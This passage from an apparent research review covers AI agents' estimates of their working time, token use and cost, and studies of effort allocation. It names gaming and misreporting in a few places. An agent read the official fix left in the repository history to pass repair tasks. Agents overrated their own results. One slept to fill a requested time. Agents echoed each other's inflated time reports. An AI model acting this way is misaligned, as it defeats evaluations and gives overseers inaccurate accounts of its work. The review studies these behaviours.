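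Agents could still be estimating in human time on short tasks. Neither model expected to be faster than a person on these tasks, which were also the ones whose durations agents overestimated most. The expected speed advantage grew to roughly tenfold on the longest tasks, where the forecasts were closest to the real durations. That pattern fits a model that starts from human time and reduces it more for longer tasks. The reduction also depends on the type of work. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its graphical interface, both models expected people to be faster.

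Whether the discount is too small depends on how accurate the estimates for people are. On average, Fable 5 estimated that it would need about three times its real running time and that a person would need four times as long as that, or around 12 times its real running time. By the same calculation, Sol's estimate for a person was about 21 times its own real running time. If people do need that long, Fable 5 should have divided its human estimate by 12 rather than 4 to get its own time, and Sol should have divided by 21 rather than 3.

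Nobody timed people on these tasks, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. METR attributes the difference to agents taking fewer actions, because they often write code in one go and look up less, and to many of them writing code much faster. It gives no exact factor because speed varies with the provider and the set-up.

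If agents are also "several times" faster than people on the tasks given to Fable and Sol, a discount factor of three or four is about right, and the models' main error is in estimating how long people take. If agents are 12 or 21 times faster on these tasks, the models' estimates of human time are fine and the discount is too small. Timing some professionals on the same tasks would show which is the case.

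METR's time horizons don't show whether agents estimate their own working time in human hours. A two-hour time horizon means that an agent has a predicted 50% success rate on tasks that take a human expert two hours. It measures the difficulty of the work the agent can do, and the agent may need only a fraction of those two hours to do it.

A stock guess also fits the estimate of an hour and a half on ProgramBench, but not the whole range of tasks, because the models clearly gave longer estimates for longer types of work. More plausibly, an agent has a usual figure for each type of task. All three agents in the October test had a median forecast of 15 minutes, although their median running times differed by a factor of two.

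Forecasts also changed little when the software around the model (the harness) changed. Fable's estimates for ProgramBench tasks agreed to within 20% whether it ran in Claude Code or Codex. But the harness can substantially change how long a run takes. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 in both harnesses with the same instructions about how long to work, it typically took 1.7 times as long in Codex. The estimates seem to reflect what the task looks like and who is doing it, but not much of what determines the speed of a particular run.

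The models' explanations are consistent with this. When they explained an estimate for a person, they sometimes named the programmer who first wrote the software in question. For their own estimates, they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. Adding up such steps at roughly human speed might produce too long a figure. But these explanations are weak evidence of where the estimates came from, because a model can write a reasonable explanation for a number it reached in another way.

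### Working out how long a finished run took

After a run, an agent no longer has to predict anything, and the transcript contains evidence of how much it did. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that models infer elapsed time from the amount of text:

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

Fable 5.1 wrote at about 80 tokens per second in the October tests, and at that speed 48,000 tokens would take ten minutes. To estimate its working time this way, a model needs a rough count of its tokens and its speed. The method is less useful for the user's side of a conversation, because a person may spend ten minutes composing one sentence or paste in a long document in a second.

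Wang and colleagues gave six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses of very different lengths and asked which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. They told the models that the same system had written both at a constant speed. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when they also received the token counts.

The researchers then added false timestamps that gave the longer response the shorter duration, and counted an answer as correct if it followed the timestamps. When token counts were also shown, the two smallest models were correct only 13% and 16% of the time, because they mostly still judged by length. Two larger models were correct 40% and 49% of the time. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning were correct 94% and 99% of the time, so they could rely on the timestamps over the usual link between length and duration.

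Models can also act on this link between tokens and time. In another of the experiments, a model had to find a bomb on a grid before it exploded, and every token of reasoning used up some of the remaining time, for example 5 seconds for 500 tokens. Two of the four models wrote less at each step as the deadline approached. A third barely changed its already short replies. The fourth cut its reasoning sharply after the first step even without a time limit, but it cut more under time pressure.

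Models also gave slightly shorter answers when a user claimed to be in a hurry. This may be weaker evidence that models take time into account than it seems, because "quick" and "brief" often go together in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues discuss this possibility.

These experiments show that models associate more text with more time, which is easier than estimating how many minutes have passed. After each short task, Garikaparthi asked the models how long it had taken, without giving them any timing information. GPT-4o estimated around 42 seconds for responses that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated around 32 seconds for responses that had taken 19. For the four agent runs that had lasted about ten minutes, GPT-4o estimated roughly 30 seconds or less. GPT-5's estimates for its own six agent runs ranged from 0.4 to 28 times the real duration.

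Agents in a normal harness do much better. For 23 tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1, Sol and Astra how long their own finished runs had taken, and removed sources of information one at a time:

- With a tool that returned the elapsed time, the answers were almost exact.
- With their ordinary tools but no such timer, the agents were still close to the real duration.
- With all tools switched off, the answers changed little.
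- With a copy of the transcript sent directly to the model, outside the harness, they again changed little.
- With timestamps and other mentions of time removed from that copy, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and those of Fable and Astra rose to about 2.6.

The earlier version of the study found clearly worse answers when the transcript was used outside the harness, so the October results suggest that the time cues themselves matter more than that version implied. If agents depend on such cues, giving them clocks and logs of past durations is an obvious remedy.

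However, the last step removed the models' reasoning as well as the time cues, while the other copies of the transcript had included the reasoning. Reasoning may take up nearly all of the time spent on an exam question, so without it the transcript has little that shows how long the run took. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from exam questions. Without these questions, the typical errors were a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Removing the reasoning may therefore explain part of the large errors on the full set.

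For longer work, the length of the transcript is a good guide to running time. *Your agents are not time aware* found a correlation of 0.91 between the two. This makes sense for ProgramBench, where agents spent more than 80% of their time generating text rather than waiting for tools. The October paper specifies that the 0.91 was for the number of visible events in Claude Code, and that the correlation in Codex was only 0.52. The agents' own reports had correlations of 0.86 in Claude Code and 0.48 in Codex, so the event count ranked the runs slightly better than the agents did in both harnesses.

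The earlier study reported a correlation of about 0.4 between the agents' answers and running time after controlling for transcript length. This suggests that the agents didn't judge by length alone and also used other information, most likely timestamps.

Other agents' messages can also influence an estimate. In the AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies work together, an agent that had seen another's estimate gave one within 2 minutes of it, while the gap was 19 minutes in comparable cases where the agent hadn't seen the other's estimate. Once, an agent reported more than 80 minutes of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

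### Keeping to a requested time

An agent with a clock can control how long it works even if it doesn't know how long the task needs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by telling agents to keep working on a task for a set time, from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times, with a different duration each time, and could check the time as it worked.

Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in only 4%. Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18, while its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9. Fable had the most accurate forecasts but was the worst at keeping to a requested time. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times.

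An agent that finishes on time has not always worked for the whole period. In 14 of 158 classifiable Astra runs, the agent explicitly slept after it appeared to have finished the task.

When agents are asked to work for a set time, the model affects their response more than the harness does. The researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 tasks and compared how strongly each pairing responded to requests for longer times, with 1 meaning a proportional response. Switching harnesses changed a model's score by about 0.15, while the two models differed by about 0.7. The earlier study had attributed much of the difference in running times to the harness, because Codex tended to stop sooner than Claude Code.

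In some of its overruns, Fable didn't count the time it spent reasoning before it first checked the clock. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a difficult chemistry question in Codex, it reasoned for ten minutes before checking the clock, said that it wanted to pace itself against the requested time, and answered at 15 minutes. It did the same in Claude Code on the hardest questions, which suggests that the habit comes from the model.

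### Judging whether the work is finished

How long an agent runs also depends on when it considers its work good enough. For example, an agent might expect to spend an hour on a program but stop after 20 minutes because it wrongly believes the program works. It will have overestimated its running time, even if a working version would have taken the full hour.

*Your agents are not time aware* therefore asked agents to rate their own ProgramBench results from 0 to 100 without seeing the official tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average, and their ratings were only weakly related to their actual scores on individual tasks. In the later runs, Sol rated itself 7 points too high, while Opus 5 rated itself 11 to 15 points too low.

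Differences in the question may partly explain why Opus 4.8 overrated itself and Opus 5 underrated itself. The prompt told Opus 4.8 to estimate its score at the end of the run from its "own sense of effort", which could mean how hard it had tried. Opus 5 was asked in a separate message after the run how well it had done, and that kind of question can suggest that something went wrong.

Wording is unlikely to explain Sol's largest errors. It sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for a program that passed fewer than half of the tests. On php-src, the PHP language's source code, Sol and Opus 5 both recognized that the work had gone badly but rated it at around 70, when their actual scores were 7 and 14.5, respectively.

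## Can agents predict the tokens and money they will spend?

Agents usually overestimate how long they will work but underestimate how many tokens they will use. Providers charge for every token, so an underestimate means a larger bill than the agent predicted. Some error is unavoidable because the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on two runs of the same task.

### How much the cost of a task varies

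Bai and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from software projects, each with the project's code and tests for checking the fix. Eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three versions of Claude Sonnet, attempted every task four times in the same harness, OpenHands.

An average task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding question answered in one reply, and about 1,200 times as many as a longer coding conversation. Most of the extra tokens were input, which cost more than the output even with caching. Bai and colleagues followed one run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 call by call. The cost of cache reads rose slowly and steadily, while sudden jumps in cost came when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote scripts.

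The most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest, averaged over repeated runs. When the same model repeated a task, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. The cost of expensive tasks also varied more from run to run, which made it harder to predict.

When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then stopped rising. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Differences in task difficulty can't explain this pattern, because the comparison is between runs of the same task. But an agent that gets stuck will both spend more and fail more often, so the result doesn't show that the expensive runs would have done better with fewer tokens.

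The amount also depends on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on average. The models' ranking by token use was much the same on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved and the 100 that all eight failed. GPT-5 used under half a million extra tokens on the failed tasks compared with the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra. A good forecast therefore has to allow for the chance of a long, unsuccessful run, which an agent can't rule out before it starts.

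Human difficulty ratings predict token use only weakly. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' ratings of how long each task would take a professional developer. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means that they put every pair of tasks in the same order and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.32 means that the rankings agreed on about 66% of pairs. Among tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Among tasks rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. An agent that estimated tokens from human time would therefore get the general trend right but be badly wrong about many individual tasks.

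### Why a cheaper model can cost more

To turn tokens into money, an agent also needs the price per token. A low price doesn't guarantee a low bill, because models differ so much in how many tokens they use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of questions and compared the bills for every pair of models on every set. The model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. In a revised version with twelve sets of tasks, including some for agents, they found such reversals in 32% of comparisons. The models also changed between the versions, so the agent tasks may not account for the whole increase.

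In the first version, Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but its total bill was $643, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. The main reason was thinking tokens, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and that providers charge for as output. On one probability problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, so Gemini's answer cost about 2.5 times as much. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without thinking tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

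In the most extreme case reported, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of general knowledge, even though Gemini's list price was lower. However, Haiku ran with extended thinking off and would have cost more with it on. On the same test, Gemini 3 Flash still cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which ran at high reasoning effort.

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict the cost of single questions. The length of the question was almost useless for this. An estimate based on the five most similar earlier questions had an average error 23% smaller than using the model's average cost as the estimate. They also ran 60 competition mathematics problems six times each on three models. For the same problem, the largest number of thinking tokens was on average 2.6 times the smallest, and in one case 9.7 times.

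They conclude that even a perfect forecaster would be wrong by at least 29% on average. However, the 29% is the standard deviation of repeated runs divided by their mean, which differs from the average error. If the variation were normally distributed, the best possible forecast would miss by about 23% on average. That is still a large error for a single mathematics question, and an agent's runs have more chances to diverge because each tool result can change what the agent does next.

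An agent that delegates part of its work to another model therefore can't reliably estimate the cost from listed prices alone. It also needs to know how much the other model tends to reason and how many turns it tends to take. In the revised study, one model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task.

### Asking an agent for a forecast

An agent can often inspect a task before starting work, and Bai and colleagues tested whether this helps it predict its token use. They gave each agent a problem report and access to the project's code, and asked it to forecast the tokens it would need for the repair. The agent could read files and run existing tests, but it was not allowed to fix anything. It had to forecast input and output tokens separately and break them down by stage, such as reading, debugging and verification. The instructions included one worked example, and each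 model made three forecasts per task.

The forecasts correlated only weakly with the real figures. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation. Most models predicted output better than input. Kimi-K2 was the exception, with a correlation of 0.38 for input. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the others on both.

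The human difficulty ratings, which sort tasks into three broad categories of human time, may have predicted token use about as well as the agents did after inspecting the code. The Kendall's tau between the ratings and token use was 0.32, which would correspond to an ordinary correlation of nearly 0.5 if both followed normal distributions. This conversion is rough because some tasks use far more tokens than most.

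All eight models forecast too few tokens. The errors were largest for input tokens, where the forecasts stayed within a narrow range even when actual use rose into the millions. Bai and colleagues checked whether the worked example had caused this by giving the agents a number to stay close to. The example forecast 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens for a bug in a fairly large project. They removed it and repeated the test with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that still followed the instructions reliably without it. The underestimates became worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example had therefore improved the forecasts, perhaps partly because its large figure pulled the agents' guesses upward.

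Forecasting can also be expensive. The forecast cost more than twice as much as the task for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, 32% as much for Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2. If a typical task costs $1, a 32-cent forecast is worthwhile only if it saves the user more than 32 cents on average, for example by leading them to cancel some very expensive runs. The added cost could be lower when the agent then does the task, because it has already read some of the code.

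### Updating the forecast during a run

An estimate can improve once the run has begun, because the number of calls so far and the test results are then known. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting program that uses this information. The program runs outside the agent and makes no calls to a language model.

TokenCast describes any stretch of a run with three numbers. These are the number of calls, n, the growth in the input from the start of the stretch to the end, g, and a remainder, b. If the input at the start has L tokens, the stretch uses

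total tokens = n × L + b

The remainder b covers the model's output and any growth in the input within the stretch. When stretch A comes just before stretch B, the remainder for the two together is

b(A and B) = b(A) + b(B) + n(B) × g(A)

The last term is the cost of re-sending what stretch A added to the conversation. If an agent reads 20,000 tokens of files in stretch A and makes 30 calls in stretch B, those files add 600,000 tokens to the input of stretch B. An early decision to read a large file can thus add far more tokens than the file contains.

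The program learns from recorded runs. One set of statistical models predicts the remaining tokens directly, and another predicts the three numbers for the coming stretches and combines them. A final model corrects the result. The most useful information after each call includes the size of the latest input, the number of items left in the agent's plan and the number of calls without progress. In one recorded repair, the forecast rose when a check failed and fell after the agent found a workaround.

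Ouyang and colleagues tested TokenCast on 11,712 runs by six models, in two harnesses. The 240 tasks covered software repair, questions that require a search, general-knowledge questions and questions about long documents. The researchers compared TokenCast with the agents' own forecasts, using Bai and colleagues' method, and with three methods designed to predict the length of a single response. They also calculated a reference figure, the median of earlier runs by the same model on the same kind of task. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on software repair.

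| Forecasting method | Average error before the run, in tokens | Average error for the remaining tokens, after each call |
|---|---|---|
| Median of earlier runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| The agent's own forecast | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| Best response-length method | 157,000 | 115,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

The median run used 245,000 tokens in one harness and 315,000 in the other, so even TokenCast's predictions before a run started had an error of about half the tokens in a typical run.

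TokenCast's advantage comes almost entirely from information that appears during a run. Across all models and task types, its errors before the run started were on average 2.2% larger than those of the best other method, and it lost 15 of 24 comparisons. Once calls had finished, it won every comparison, and its errors for the remaining tokens were 27.8% smaller on average. Ouyang and colleagues report an overall improvement of 14.5%, but this averages over four points in a run, at two of which TokenCast predicts only the current call's tokens. They used a demanding standard, comparing TokenCast with whichever other method did best in each case.

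On software repair, the six agents' forecasts before the run had errors 12% to 22% smaller than those of the median, although the agents hadn't seen the earlier runs. So inspecting the task helped their forecasts. When they forecast the remaining tokens, their errors were only 2% to 13% smaller than the median's, while TokenCast's were 30% to 54% smaller. The record of a run contains a good deal of information about how many tokens remain, but the agents made little use of it.

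The agents were also too confident. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for a range that should contain the real figure 90% of the time. The ranges they gave before a run contained it 52.7% of the time. TokenCast's ranges, about twice as wide, contained it 82% of the time. However, TokenCast's ranges had been adjusted using separate tasks. The agents' ranges had not, and the same adjustment might have improved their coverage considerably.

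TokenCast's accuracy depends on training on similar tasks. On a new type of task, its errors in predicting the remaining tokens were 1.47 times as large as those of the agents' own forecasts. After training on 20 tasks of that type, they were 0.85 times as large. An agent's own estimate may therefore be better for unfamiliar work until there are a few records to train TokenCast on.

Ouyang and colleagues also replayed recorded runs to test whether the forecasts could help control a budget. With TokenCast, a stopping rule used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. Some of those runs had ended in failure, so the replay doesn't show how many solved tasks a user would get for the money.

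### What the model's activations contain

Agents might make poor forecasts even if the model has some internal signal of how much it is about to write. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for such a signal in small and medium-sized open models. They trained probes on the activations that a model computes from the prompt, before it writes the first word of its reply. The probes could predict several features of the reply, including its length and the number of reasoning steps. Predicted length correlated strongly with actual length in instruction-tuned models, and less strongly in base models.

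When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length themselves, the base models' answers had almost no correlation with the real length, and most of the others did only slightly better. They conclude that the models have limited awareness of their own plans. The comparison favors the probes, though, because they were trained on many examples with the correct lengths, while the models had no such training.

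A probe might also succeed by recognizing the kind of question. Essay requests usually get long answers, so a probe could predict length from the type of request even if the model had not planned a length. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using linear probes, which compute only a weighted sum of activations. On school mathematics problems, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B missed the answer's length by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. A simple model given only the question's words and length achieved about half of this improvement, so the activations contained more information about answer length than the simple model could extract from the text.

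The probe was also fairly close to the best possible result. When Llama answered the same question ten times, the length of each answer typically differed from the median length of the others by about 35 tokens, and nothing in the prompt could predict that variation. Across the five sets of ordinary questions, the probes' errors were 57% to 88% as large as those of the constant guess.

Merzouk and colleagues then trained probes to predict the number of tokens left at each point in the answer. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and question set, these probes did better than counting down from the initial estimate. The estimate seems to change as the model writes. In another small model, Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction, but fell by about one token at comparable points elsewhere. The rise may reflect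 a change in how the model represents the work left, or the probe may only have learned that "Wait" tends to come before more text.

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the signal could affect length by adding the probe's direction to Llama's activations as it generated answers. The average answer grew from 227 tokens to 283, and it shrank to 155 when they subtracted the direction. This worked well at only one of the three layers they tried, and they chose that layer after seeing the results. They didn't test random directions, so adding a different vector of the same size might also have changed the length. The opposite effects of adding and subtracting make the result more convincing, but they don't show that the signal normally helps determine when the model stops.

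Even a perfect forecast of the next reply's length would help little in predicting what an agent's run will cost. Merzouk and colleagues excluded every answer that reached 1,024 tokens. In the TokenCast tests, GPT-5.4's typical repair took about 20 calls, and 99% of the tokens were input. Most of that input depends on files the agent hasn't opened yet and calls it hasn't decided to make.

The TokenCast comparison offers a limited test of whether activations contain a forecast for a whole run. Two of the response-length methods use activations, and for Qwen3.8-27B, Ouyang and colleagues could read them from the agent's own model. Before the run, the better method's forecast of total tokens was off by 209,000, compared with 221,000 for the agent's stated forecast. For the remaining tokens, the errors were 171,000 and 173,000. Reading activations therefore added little to what the agent could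 already state. However, these methods read only the model's last layer and fewer than 2,000 tokens of text, and Dong and colleagues found that information about length was strongest in the middle layers. A probe that reads the middle layers and more text might find more.

### Why time estimates run high and token estimates run low

An agent can overestimate its time and underestimate its tokens without contradicting itself, because the provider charges for the history again with every call. In the fifty-call run from the first section, each call adds 2,000 tokens. If the model writes half of them at 80 tokens per second, it writes 50,000 tokens in about ten minutes, while the provider processes 3 million tokens in total. An agent that forecast 30 minutes and 150,000 tokens would overestimate the time by a factor of three and underestimate the tokens by a factor of twenty. Yet its token forecast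 would be a reasonable guess at the length of the finished transcript, which is about 110,000 tokens.

Differences between the models in the two kinds of study can't fully explain the pattern, because GPT-5 overestimated its time in Garikaparthi's agent tasks and underestimated its tokens in Bai and colleagues' agent tasks.

The tasks and harnesses differed, but in the TokenCast tests, GPT-5.4's median run on the same kind of repair lasted only 129 seconds, and agents overestimate their time most on short tasks. If Bai and colleagues had also asked their agents to estimate time, many of the estimates would probably have been too high.

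Another possible explanation is that agents give similar guesses for very different tasks, so they guess too high for small tasks and too low for large ones. Forecasts of input tokens did stay in a narrow range, and time forecasts were more accurate on long tasks than on short ones. But if this were the whole explanation, agents would overestimate tokens on small tasks about as often as they underestimated them on large ones, unless their usual guess was itself too low. Most token forecasts were too low for every model. The latest time forecasts in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study also grew almost in proportion to task length and were still too long on average. So the narrow range of guesses affects the size of the error on a given task, but it doesn't explain why agents overestimate time and underestimate tokens.

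The most likely reason agents underestimate input tokens is that they overlook the earlier conversation, which the harness sends again with each call. Bai and colleagues' instructions defined input as all the tokens sent to the model but didn't mention this repetition. Their worked example seemed to allow for it without explanation, since the first reading stage lists files totaling about 130,000 tokens but counts 450,000 input tokens. Without this example, the agents underestimated input by even more.

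The re-sent history can't explain why output forecasts were also too low, because the provider charges for output only once. Agents may leave out of their forecasts the reasoning, failed attempts and repeated edits that make up much of a difficult run. That would fit Lin and colleagues' finding that agents were optimistic about whether they could finish within a budget.

The low output forecasts also help explain the errors in time. An agent's forecasts of output and time together imply a writing speed. If it expects half the output it will produce and three times the actual duration, the implied speed is a sixth of the actual one, or about 13 tokens per second for a model that writes 80. The agent would then be wrong mainly about its speed, because it expects too little work and still allows too much time for it.

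A human-time prior could explain the difference. A speed of 13 tokens per second is much faster than any person types but much slower than the model generates text, which fits the earlier evidence that agents start from human time and shorten it too little. There is no comparable human figure to raise their token estimates.

The best explanation on present evidence is that agents overestimate time because they judge it by how long people take, and underestimate tokens because they overlook the history that is re-sent to them. The evidence is indirect, because Bai and colleagues asked only for tokens and the results on time come from other runs. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking agents to forecast both time and tokens before the same run, with new output and re-sent input listed separately. They could then tell some agents that the harness re-sends the history, and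 tell others how fast they generate text. If the explanation is correct, the first group should raise their forecasts of input tokens without changing their time forecasts, and the second group should forecast shorter times without changing their token forecasts.

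## Do models spend and avoid effort as if it had a cost for them?

A model that predicts its costs badly could still act as if effort had a cost. It might reason at length only when that helps, or choose whichever of two tasks takes less work. Researchers have looked for both kinds of behavior, usually by counting the tokens a model writes.

### Models reason longer where people take longer

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models. They measured effort by time for people and by the number of reasoning tokens for models, because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). Of the seven types of problem, arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles that involve inferring a rule from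 pairs of colored grids took the most.

For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 when comparing the averages for the seven types.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, repeated the comparison with two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at low, medium and high effort. They left out the grid puzzles. Within the other six types, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, and their average was almost identical at all three settings. The correlation across types was about 0.89 at each setting.

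Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns during training how to divide its effort between problems, and that the effort setting doesn't change this. However, the setting barely changed how many tokens the models used for arithmetic and had only a modest effect elsewhere, so the correlations had little opportunity to change.

Reading time could also produce part of the match, since long problems take people longer to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used problems about choosing between possible explanations. Problem length and human response time correlated at 0.67, but GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still tracked human times after the researchers controlled for length.

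*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) tested whether people's response times and models' reasoning lengths also rise together on questions with no correct answer. In the experiment, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. In some pairs, both posts contained the same slur, so the slur couldn't settle the choice. On these pairs, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning.

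The correlation between human time and model tokens was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged all the decisions that involved the same combination of offensive terms. Averaging removes much of the noise in human response times, such as the noise from people who rush through surveys. So the models tend to use more tokens on the kinds of case people find hard, but their token counts poorly predict how long a person will spend on a particular case.

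### Why the match does not imply a human price

A problem with more steps tends to take longer for anything that solves it step by step, so these correlations don't show that a model measures its effort in human time, or that effort has a cost for the model. A car's fuel use and a pedestrian's walking time are correlated in the same way, because both rise with the length of the route.

A correlation also doesn't measure how many tokens a model writes per unit of human time. If a model wrote ten times as many tokens on every problem, its correlation with human times would stay the same. Davidson's results suggest that this rate varies between models, because the same change in difficulty lengthened Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning by 51% and Qwen 3.5 9B's by 306%.

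Some critics of de Varda and colleagues suspect that models learn to write more about hard problems because the worked examples for those problems are longer. Davidson replies that many reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, and that the moderation task was new and had no correct answer to memorize. But Davidson accepts that models may have learned a general habit of reasoning longer about close comparisons, which would produce the match even if the models weighed no costs.

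A decision to give up would be better evidence that effort has a cost, because it means forgoing a possible success to save effort. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) looked for such decisions by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same grid puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, and many of the quick failures involved little work on the grid. This is consistent with some people stopping when they saw little chance of success. The models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

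The models may have continued past the point where more reasoning was worthwhile. But long failures can also be part of a good policy if continuing raises the chance of success on average. Wang proposes giving a model different token limits on the same problem to see whether accuracy keeps rising as the limit increases. The data are also limited because each model tried each puzzle only once, so the result comes from comparing different models. And on a test of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed the groups separately.

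### Does the spending suit the task?

A model could use effort sensibly without treating it as a cost, for example by switching to a more efficient method when a task gets bigger. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested for this kind of switching with a puzzle. The model saw the results of several trials, each with the values of some yes-or-no variables and an outcome, and had to find the two variables that determined the outcome. It could check one pair of variables after another, or use each trial to rule out every pair that didn't fit. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

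Models from DeepSeek and Qwen mostly checked pairs one by one when there were few variables and relied more on ruling pairs out as the number of variables grew. They shifted less, and the Qwen models hardly at all, when the outcome depended on whether the two variables differed, a case where each trial typically rules out fewer pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can weigh how much computation they use against its benefit, even if they were never rewarded for using less.

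The method changed with the task, but the experiment never varied the cost of computation. A model might rule pairs out because this is more accurate on long lists, or because worked solutions to similar problems use that method. The method labels are also imperfect. Another language model assigned them, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test examples.

Effort settings allow a more direct test, because researchers can run the same model on the same task at several settings. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* with eight models on mathematics, science questions, terminal tasks and software repair. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

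On software repairs of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it reasoned longer and partly because its average number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. At higher settings, agents spent more of their time checking their work and looked for existing solutions more often. Sol read the official fix, which the test environment had left in the project's history, on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort.

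Switching reasoning off could also raise the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 with low reasoning effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

Sun and colleagues describe the effort setting as a multiplier on computation, whereas Hu and Wang describe it as a ceiling. A ceiling would leave easy tasks unaffected, because the model finishes them well below the limit. GPT-OSS's behavior on arithmetic fits a ceiling, but the behavior of the eight models in the later study doesn't. Developers may have built their settings differently, so a result from one model's setting may not apply to another's.

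Whether a higher setting is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the results. One measure that combines the two is

cost per success = average cost of a run ÷ probability of success

When a model solves a task at every effort setting, more effort doesn't raise its chance of success, so the cost per success rises as fast as the cost of a run. On other tasks, more effort can lower the cost per success. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) compared 90 runs in which agents built the same application. Going from high to extra-high effort raised the share of perfect first attempts from 28% to 89% and added 9% to 29% to the cost, so the cost per perfect first attempt fell by about 60%. Users also had to ask for far fewer corrections. The study was observational, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

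The benefit is often smaller than that. According to DeepSeek figures quoted in *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% but used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. If all questions counted equally, each additional correct answer would have taken about as many extra output tokens as answering 16 questions at the lower setting. Those tokens could be worth using for an engineer checking a bridge but not for someone doing a crossword, yet the effort setting is the same for both.

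Sun and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably choose the right setting from the task description. It worked better to start at the lowest setting and move up only after a check showed that the answer was wrong. This matched or improved on the success rate of the highest setting for every model and benchmark, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. It requires a reliable check, which many tasks don't have.

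### How wording and the harness change spending

If a model weighed effort against results by its own standard, small changes in a request shouldn't make it work much harder for the same result. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested many such changes, varying the instructions while keeping the goal and the tests the same. They preregistered their hypotheses and decision thresholds and analyzed 4,644 runs of six large open models and Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 coding tasks.

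| Added instruction | Reasoning tokens, compared with the ordinary prompt | What the extra reasoning contained |
|---|---|---|
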